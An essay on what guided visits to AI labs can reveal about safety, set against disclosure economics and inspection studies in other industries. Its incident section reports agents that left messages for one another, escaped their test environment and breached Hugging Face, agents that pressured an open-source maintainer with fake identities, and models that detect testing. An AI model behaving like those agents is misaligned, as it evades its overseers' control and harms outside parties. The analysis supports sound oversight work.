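According to a well-known argument in economics, a host cannot gain by hiding things. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100, and the seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is bad, so he withholds nothing.

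If the argument held for AI labs, the company with the best safety records would open them to visitors. The companies that stayed closed would then look worse than average, so the best of those would open their records too, and so on until only the worst company had nothing to gain by opening its own. A reader who accepted this would have to assume the worst about the eight closed floors at Anthropic.

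That would be unreasonable, because the argument depends on conditions that a lab visit does not meet. Grossman's buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can detect any withholding. A visitor to a lab usually has no idea which tests the company has run. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers keep quiet about things that would move the share price without affecting the company's earnings. One of its explanations is that investors cannot be sure the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

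Legitimate secrecy gives similar cover. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it would reduce the present value of the firm's cash flows, and uses the idea to explain why managers disclose some things and not others. The design of an unreleased model clearly qualifies, and a description of a weakness in the company's safeguards probably does too, because attackers could use it.

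Legitimate reasons for refusing a request make a refusal weaker evidence of unsound practice. In the invented example, suppose the visitor asks to see the record of last quarter's safety tests. A company with sound practice shows the record if it can, and one with unsound practice always refuses. If every company were free to show its record, a refusal would prove that the practice was unsound. But suppose half of the sound companies and half of the unsound ones cannot show it, because the tests are unfinished or a security rule forbids it. Sound companies then refuse half the time and unsound ones always refuse, so a refusal lowers our belief that the practice is sound from 50% to 33%. This is still a bigger change than a favourable report would produce.

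Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available pieces of data, which resembles a tour more than the apples example does. The salesman then shows the most favourable few. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers audiences who cannot tell how much data the sender had. A nearly optimal strategy for the sender may be to exaggerate the result and then choose data that look the way real data would if the exaggeration were true. Real data usually include some disappointments. A host might therefore let guests see a few harmless failures, since a spotless lab would be hard to believe. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had this in mind when it let a reporter inspect its failing office shop, but a minor failure of that kind is weaker evidence of openness than it first appears.

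Experiments also suggest that people treat silence less harshly than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of visit reports get hardly any feedback, since the truth may take years to come out. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which some senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They expected that showing one and hiding the other would look suspicious, so they disclosed more bad news, but the receivers did not become more suspicious. Similarly, guests who are shown much of a company's research and told nothing about its incidents may not become more suspicious.

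### Can a host persuade a rational audience?

Tours can persuade even people who reason well, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly to a judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor designed it.

The same model applies if we replace the prosecutor with a host. The audience thinks there is a 30% chance that the company's practice is sound, and will approve of the company if that figure reaches 50%. It never approves without a tour, and it approves 30% of the time if the tour fully reveals the practice.

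The host can do better than either by designing a tour that always looks good when the practice is sound, and looks good 3 times in 7 when it is not. Out of 100 such companies, the 30 sound ones look good, and so do 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Anyone who sees a good tour therefore thinks the practice is 50% likely to be sound, and approves. The host wins approval 60% of the time, even though people know that only 30% of companies are sound and how the host designed the tour. If unsound companies looked good any more often, a good tour would leave belief below 50%, and people would not approve.

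The audience learns something from the tour, since a bad face now proves that the practice is unsound, but its decisions are no more accurate. Without a tour, it would reject every company and judge 70 in every 100 correctly. With the tour, it correctly approves 30 sound companies and correctly rejects 40 unsound ones, which is also 70.

Real hosts have more freedom than the host in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who cannot distort or conceal the result afterwards. A company can cancel a visit or close a floor when something goes wrong. Readers of a visit report also rarely know how the company planned the route.

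Even so, the model gives readers a reason to be demanding. If the audience required 75% confidence before approving, the host could arrange a favourable report only one time in seven when the practice was unsound, and it would win approval 40% of the time. This higher standard forces the host to offer a more honest tour. The tour in the invented example, with its rates of 95% and 80%, would not persuade even the less demanding of these audiences, since a favourable report would raise their confidence only from 30% to about 34%. If an audience already approves, the host has no reason to hold a tour, because a visit could only lose that approval.

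### What does a famous guest add?

A guest's fame affects how many people read a report and how readily they believe it. It affects the likelihood ratio only if the famous guest would be more likely than another guest to write a different report if the company were unsound. A celebrated novelist who cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one would probably write much the same report about a sound company as about an unsound one.

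Grossman's example of an ulcer doctor helps explain why people fall back on reputation. A doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers may have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain the work in detail. The doctor may prefer to say, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to understand and very hard to check. Similarly, an AI company cannot teach a visiting bishop or film star in an afternoon how to evaluate a model. It tells them instead how seriously it takes safety, and they repeat this to an audience that trusts them for reasons unrelated to AI.

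A better argument for prestige is that well-known guests would damage their reputations by endorsing a company that turns out to be careless, so they may ask harder questions. They are also freer to annoy the host or refuse a nondisclosure agreement. This should make a favourable report on an unsound company less likely. But fear for one's reputation is a weak incentive if the mistake may never come to light, and a guest who is willing to challenge the host still has to recognise a bad test when shown one.

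Even a guest with the right expertise needs something to examine. A testing specialist who sees only a slide presentation may judge the lab's safety practices little better than a novelist would.

Grossman's solution is for sellers who cannot explain their quality to offer a warranty. Buyers cannot judge how well a car is built, but they can tell when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can guarantee it against breakdown. An AI company could make a similar promise about something outsiders would notice, with a penalty for breaking the promise. Ordinary readers could then hold the company to its word without relying on a guest's judgement.

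### What can a tour still reveal?

The best defence of tours is that a good report contains much more than a verdict. It includes remarks, refusals and small observations, each with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher mentions over lunch that a failed test delayed a release last spring. If visitors hear a remark like that on 20% of visits to sound companies and 5% of visits to unsound ones (these figures are also invented), the ratio is 4, and belief that the company is sound rises from 50% to 80%. That is more than five separate favourable reports could achieve. If the researcher said instead that the team had skipped a test to meet a deadline, the remark might be equally strong evidence that the company is unsound.

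The urn game shows why a disappointing detail can matter so much. A B drawn at random is slightly more likely to have come from a red urn than from a yellow one. But when a sender chooses a B from ten balls, the receiver should suspect that none of the ten was an A, and ten balls from a red urn would almost certainly include an A. If senders always show their best ball, the chance that the urn is red falls below 1%. Farina and colleagues call this the "revelation effect". By the same reasoning, a weak answer to a question the host expected is worse news than a weak answer to a surprise question.

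Visitors can learn more from a refusal if they ask for something narrow. A company has many good reasons not to let a stranger walk around its research floors, but few for refusing to say whether last quarter's threat review took place. Asking several companies the same question also helps, because ordinary secrecy is a less convincing excuse for refusing if the others answer.

This defence has limits. Over two days a guest hears hundreds of remarks, and someone who hopes to be impressed, or shocked, will find a few that fit. Writers who print only the most striking ones are selecting evidence much as the host did. Staff can also prepare remarks that sound candid, especially for a visitor known to value candour. A remark deserves the most weight when the host had no reason to want it made and the visitor could check it afterwards with someone else. Readers can also learn from refusals, so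 visitors would help them by publishing what they asked for and did not get, along with their impressions.

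## How have safety failures at AI labs come to light?

For the invented figures in the last section, we assumed that a tour misses most faults. Documented failures can help test that assumption if we ask how the public learned of each one and whether a visitor to the company's office could have noticed it first.

### What can a guest see in the building?

A guest can meet the staff, hear what they say they care about, see the guards and watch a demonstration. But most of the evidence about safety practice is in records and running systems, which a guest cannot assess by sight.

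| Practice | What a guest can see or hear | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers at work; a sample test | All the results, including failures, and a list of tests that nobody ran |
| Monitoring | An alert on a screen | The share of model activity that the monitors cover, and what staff did about past alerts |
| Incidents | Stories that staff choose to tell | The incident log, with dates and the names of those who knew |
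| Containment | Guards, badges, closed floors | Network settings, and what a model under test can actually reach |
| The model | A conversation or demonstration | The version, instructions and safeguards in each place where the model runs |
| Release decisions | A written policy; the person in charge | Minutes, objections and exceptions |

Physical security is easy to mistake for evidence of broader safety. Anthropic's guards and closed floors help prevent theft, which is one part of safety. But when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in 2026, they did so through an internal software service, where guards could not have detected them.

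OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its behaviour and monitors it closely. On release, the company adds protections against misuse. A guest who tries ChatGPT in the lobby is using a released product, and learns almost nothing about the safeguards at the first two stages.

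### Why might a demonstration differ from the deployed system?

A demonstration shows one version of a model, with one set of instructions, for a few minutes, and the model can behave very differently with other instructions and surrounding software. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how readily a model would attack the computers around it. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A guest who watched ChatGPT that month could have seen a well-behaved product while a research model of comparable size was attacking another company. Someone who saw only the research model, however, would overestimate the danger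 to ordinary users.

Some failures take too long to appear in a demonstration. The agents that did most of the hacking had used an exceptional amount of reasoning on tasks they could not solve, and kept going for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. An afternoon's demonstration would have missed these failures too. OpenAI paused access and restored it after writing new tests and adding monitoring.

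Other failures are rare. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to an AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. A guest who watched five of the 122 runs, picked at random, would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no such action.

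A model may also act differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers at OpenAI write that this has already affected the results of some evaluations of whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. A demonstration staged for visitors may seem at least as artificial to a model as a test does.

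### A leak: OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

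Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity. Within days Vox had obtained documents, and Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. The signatures don't prove that the executives read the papers, but they are better evidence of what Altman knew than his apology. The public learned of them only because someone leaked them.

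OpenAI's exit agreement silenced people who could have reported safety failures, though it was not itself a safety failure in the way that an escaped agent is. A guest could have interviewed fifty members of staff without learning of the agreement, because it bound people who had left, and employees who had never tried to leave may not have known its terms. A reporter, however, could notice by telephone that former employees were not talking. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's remark that speculation about recent resignations had filled the void left by their silence.

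OpenAI soon dropped the ban from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One, the former researcher Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor (Fortune, 2025), and his accusation is unproven, but he could now make it openly. California's SB 53 has since given some legal protection to employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities.

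### Company disclosure: the breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on its systems. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked them, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert on 19 July had led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on the company's own network, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. To its credit, OpenAI went public about a day after it knew, but nobody can say whether it would have been as quick if Hugging Face had not already disclosed the attack.

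The details came out more slowly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared what the two companies had published by the end of July. OpenAI staff then revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the trouble had begun in May, according to Fortune (2026). The full technical report followed on 26 August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

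Much of what OpenAI disclosed was embarrassing. During training in May, agents started leaving messages for one another in an internal service for installing software, then used the service to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages. Staff closed a security hole and rebuilt the service. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

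Suppose a guest had toured OpenAI in June and asked the heads of security whether any model had got out of its test environment. They might have said no and believed it. The guest could also have watched an excellent monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI later found that the current version of this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but the tests in question ran without it. The guest would have seen a real safeguard that worked, much as visitors to Bolshevo saw a humane commune, and would have been wrong only to assume that OpenAI used it everywhere.

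In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it had tested the environment and that the agents combined several flaws nobody knew about. Both accounts could be true of May, but they are harder to reconcile for July, because by then a team inside the company had seen agents using the internet without permission.

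On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the breach, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that a spokesperson responded by pointing to the investigation the company had already published. The breach was already public, but the senators' questions could reveal anything the company left out of its report. Van Hollen's request would probably do more for safety, because it would let the agencies judge the models for themselves instead of reading about a past incident.

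To its credit, OpenAI then put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on hold, at considerable cost. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic has also been forthcoming, disclosing four incidents in which Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To look for others, Anthropic scanned its transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found nothing else as serious.

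No visitor's account has been nearly this detailed. But the companies decided what counted as an incident and when to publish, and Anthropic used Claude for part of its checks on Claude.

### Outside evaluators: AISI and METR

AISI found its incident during routine testing. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

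These figures don't describe what customers would experience. The agents had live internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, in configurations that neither company sells. AISI also bears some responsibility, since the agents reached real people from its own test. It reported no resulting harm and told the public about the mishap within about ten days.

AISI could find the problem because it ran the test itself and could review transcripts of what the agents had done in each run. A visitor to Anthropic would not have seen the test, which took place elsewhere, or had the transcripts to read. Anthropic said it planned its own assessment of the transcripts, so even the model's developer still had something to learn from them.

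The second case concerns the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. In October, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week outside test of the system, begun on 21 July, had found new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI's staff did not already know about these vulnerabilities, a visitor could have heard an honest description of the system without learning of them.

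### Litigation: the states' allegations

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The complaints, summarised in Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026), rest mainly on consumer protection law. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

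These are accusations by one side. OpenAI says ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack. Fortune points out that the incidents in the October complaints may all date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has found that some of the new protections do not work as intended. It could discover this without a tour because it could examine the product.

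If the allegations are true, the harm happened in private conversations on users' phones, where a visitor to the office would not have seen it. The visitor might well have met a sincere team working on protections for teenagers. To judge whether those protections worked, the visitor would have needed conversation logs and the results of tests on long conversations with distressed users.

Prosecutors can compel a lab to hand over such records, while a visitor who asks for them has to accept a refusal. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into users' safety. So far, the lawsuits have mostly made allegations public, not documents. If they reach discovery, they could show whether anyone suppressed a warning, but many cases settle before a court publishes much.

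The suits may also discourage disclosure. They cite the hacking of Hugging Face, which could not connect the attack with OpenAI until OpenAI came forward. A lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer to say less. Rules that require companies to report incidents would weaken that incentive, because staying silent would also carry legal risk.

### Which failures are missing?

None of these five cases became public through a guided visit. They do not show that visits always miss problems, or how often they do, because they include only failures that became known, and nobody can count the rest. Estimating how often visitors miss problems would require a list of visits and an accurate account of each lab's safety at the time, including visits where there was nothing to find. If a guest noticed a problem and mentioned it only to the host, the public record would not show it.

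The list is also skewed toward OpenAI, which appears in every case, though it has only a minor part in AISI's test. OpenAI makes the most popular chatbot, has many former employees, and has published a lot about its own failures. A lab that monitored nothing and admitted no outside testers might not appear at all. Counting known failures is therefore a bad way to compare companies.

In each of these cases, the important evidence was in a contract, a log, a transcript or a system's settings, and a visitor watching the staff responsible would not have seen it. Other failures of the same kinds would be just as hard to see. A visitor might be more likely to notice failures that show in how people behave.

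### Can a visitor observe safety culture?

Safety culture is the set of habits that determine whether staff report problems and whether anyone acts on the reports. It matters in the Hugging Face case, where one team had seen warning signs that had not reached the people who needed to know about them.

A perceptive guest who asked junior researchers in June about the strangest thing a model had done lately might have heard about agents leaving notes for one another. This would have required luck and researchers who felt free to answer. If the guest had then asked a manager the same question and the manager had seemed unaware of the notes, the guest would have discovered an important gap between what the researchers and the manager knew.

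Candour is most informative when it is specific. The staff whom Roose met at Anthropic worried about AI in general, as many people do. If an engineer describes a particular alert that the team missed and what the team changed afterwards, the visitor has something to check. It is better still if the engineer says this in front of a manager, because few employees will do so at a company that punishes such remarks.

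Fear among staff is harder to interpret. They may be afraid of the technology or of their employer, and the second is a much worse sign for safety. People who fear their employer may look to the press officer before they answer, or refuse to discuss something the company has already published. But researchers protecting an unreleased model will also be guarded in conversation. Hao's profile described OpenAI as secretive four years before the exit agreements became public. She may have noticed something real about the company without finding a document to explain it, though she had also talked to many people away from the office.

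Disagreement among staff is perhaps the best sign for a visitor to look for, because it is hard to stage convincingly. Some people in a large lab will think the next release should wait, so a visitor who hears this from nobody has probably met a selected group, or one that does not feel free to talk. Public departures give visitors a natural way to raise the subject. ABC News reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. This is only one person's judgement, but a visitor could ask Coxon's former colleagues about it and notice whether they discuss the argument or only the person who made it. A visitor to OpenAI could usefully ask the same about the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, who dispute the company's reasons.

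Guests can also ask about rules that staff should know by heart. Since the breach, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A guest could ask an on-call engineer what the time limit is, who is allowed to stop a run, and when somebody last stopped one. If the engineer did not know, that would reveal a gap between policy and practice. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because people can know a rule and still hesitate to halt an expensive run. The guest would need the alert log to check whether staff hesitate.

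## What makes an inspection informative in other industries?

An AI lab's alert log is the kind of record that inspectors of hospitals, kitchens and factories routinely read. In those industries, researchers have sometimes measured what happened while the inspector was away and compared it with what the inspector saw. Nobody has done this for visits to AI labs, so the best evidence about what makes a visit informative comes from other industries.

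### What changes when an inspector is in the building?

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, sends its surveyors without warning, but the whole hospital knows once they arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients fare differently during these visits, using records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The records came from Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older people. Of the patients admitted during a survey week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

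The hospitals could not choose the week, and the patients were similar, so the surveyors' presence is the most likely cause. The effect may be very small, since the margin of error runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points. Infection rates and the other safety measures in the study did not change noticeably. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suspected staff were more vigilant in general, rather than rushing to fix what surveyors check.

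Even an unannounced inspector sees a slightly better hospital than patients usually get, and this can happen without the staff trying to impress anyone. Engineers at an AI lab might likewise read alerts more carefully when a visitor is in the room.

### How much does advance notice matter?

Advance warning helps the host much more. Health inspectors in Las Vegas often check several kitchens in the same casino or shopping mall in one visit. The first kitchen is surprised, but the others have probably heard that an inspector is there. In *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, Makofske (2021) used more than six years of inspection times to compare the same kitchens when they were inspected first and when they were inspected later. When a kitchen was inspected first, inspectors cited it for 31% more critical violations and gave it 21% more demerits. The later kitchens can hardly have had more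 than a few hours to prepare.

Inspections miss more violations when they are scheduled in advance. In May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, at a time agreed in advance. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors test for in both formats. The video inspections found 53% fewer of them, and the whole decrease disappeared when an inspector next came in person. Video may have made some of these tests less reliable, but that can't easily explain why the first in-person visits afterwards found 28% more violations of all kinds than inspections had before the video calls began. The kitchens had apparently let their standards slip once they knew when to expect the inspector.

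Air pollution monitoring shows that hosts may take advantage of a timetable when they are at risk of failing an inspection. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air monitors run only one day in three or six, and it has published the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. Around monitors on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on days they ran. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the same county's air had been good. There was no gap where monitors ran every day. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less on a monitoring day.

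The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) similarly found that fine-particle pollution averaged 9% higher when monitors on the three-day schedule were off. It was also 4% higher when daily monitors were off, although these have no published days off to exploit. The Inspector General suggests that local agencies might be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, but the analysis did not show malice at any particular site. If the difference counted, 18% of the sites where the air was worse while monitors were off would go from meeting the legal standard to failing it. The EPA agreed to restrict who receives the calendar.

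The best evidence against surprise visits comes from Denmark. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) gave 23 public hospitals a survey date, then sent surveyors to 12 of them, picked at random, about three months early. Compliance was only 0.6 percentage points lower in the surprised hospitals. The team had expected surprise to double the share of failures, from 5% to 10%, but the margin of error rules out a gap that large.

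But Ehlers and colleagues had agreed with the hospitals that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. The Danish result fits Zou's finding that the gap nearly vanishes in counties with clean air. Notice seems to make an inspection less informative when the host has something to lose, as an AI company does when it invites a journalist. After its own trial in 2017, Australia nonetheless made short-notice assessment compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

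### Who should choose and pay the inspector?

An inspector can see a fault and still leave it out of the report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The written rules look strict. Auditors must have technical qualifications and recertify every two years, they may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they can lose their licence for a false report.

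*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would produce more honest reports. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched these rechecks earned more.

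The other plants carried on as before, paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. That was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so auditors had presumably been skipping some of them. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had some of these plants rechecked too, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, but the rechecks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed that the plant was complying.

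The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the old system's main fault was its incentives, more than the people it attracted.

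Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, since 39% of the particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit.

Few visitors to AI labs take a fee from the host, but a journalist or scholar who hopes for another invitation is in a similar position to an auditor who hopes for another contract. The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the lab should choose the visitors, pay their expenses and recheck part of their work.

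### What can random inspections change?

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator did not pick. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the decline lasted at least five years and that the team found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or company survival.

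The same three researchers found a smaller effect in a much larger federal study of 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of selection and the next three, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction over five years. The 3% is an average across all the workplaces selected, including the fifth or so that nobody inspected, while the 9% is the effect of each inspection over a longer period. The researchers committed to the analysis behind the 3% estimate before they saw the results, so that estimate deserves more weight. Inspections probably do prevent injuries,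 though fewer than the California study suggested.

These studies measured whether workplaces became safer, not whether inspectors got an accurate picture of them. An inspector who can cite a firm for a missing machine guard may make the workplace safer even after overlooking several other faults. A guest at an AI lab can't issue citations, so a tour can't be expected to improve safety in this way.

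Levine also explains why the team used insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs. In the late 1980s the federal regulator imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, presumably because the plants had become better at recording injuries. Incident logs at AI labs can be misread in the same way, since a higher count may reflect better recording and not more incidents.

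### Two visits to clothing suppliers

On 20 August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety, written by Social Accountability International. The organisation's *Q & A* (2012) confirms the date. Three weeks later the factory burned down and more than 250 people died. A federal report, which the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* summarises, found that the building had no fire alarms and that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but that does not explain why the workers could not get out.

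According to a press report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, two inspectors visited the factory and examined its working conditions, and it passed. RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, had never visited the factory and had subcontracted the audit to a local firm. Social Accountability International relied in turn on certifiers such as RINA, so both organisations endorsed what the local firm said it had seen.

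Survivors recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, says in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire* that fire extinguishers were put up only on days when auditors came. The campaign has taken the victims' side in a long dispute with RINA, which is a reason to treat its account with some care. RINA stood by its report and argued in 2013 that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. Even if they did, a photograph can't show whether an exit is locked during the shift. An inspector who arrived unannounced, tried the doors and talked to workers away from the factory would have had a much better chance of finding out.

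RINA later refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. Social Accountability International stopped certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan, but cited confidentiality when labour groups asked to see the audit reports.

In June 2023 the online fashion company Shein appealed directly to the public by flying a group of American influencers to Guangzhou, in southern China, where they toured a bright, modern company site and a warehouse. Their videos showed clean rooms and relaxed workers, and one guest said an employee had been surprised by the rumours about Shein in the United States.

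The influencers' videos may have been accurate about the showcase site they toured, but thousands of outside suppliers make most of Shein's clothes. Researchers for Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, had visited some of these suppliers for a 2021 report and found people working about 75 hours a week. For a follow-up in 2024, the group interviewed 13 workers from six factories and heard much the same. That sample is small, and Public Eye campaigns against the industry's practices, but Shein's own audits also found serious problems at suppliers in 2023, including two cases of child labour.

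### Can a site with secrets allow an inspection?

An AI company might reply that an inspector who can open any file can also leak it. Governments had the same worry about inspectors at chemical and nuclear plants, where secrets can include weapons designs, and negotiated ways to deal with it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member state to request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected state can't refuse, but it may protect its secrets through managed access. Its staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. They can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty. If they still keep inspectors out of an area, they must make every reasonable effort to settle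 the concern in another way.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide factory is hiding nerve agent in a storeroom, and the factory wants to protect the recipe for a new product. The inspectors can test a sample from the storeroom with an instrument set to report only the chemicals on the treaty's lists, so they learn whether it contains nerve agent without learning the recipe.

This is a good design, but it has had little testing in the cases it was meant for, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. It is also slow, since the host may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site.

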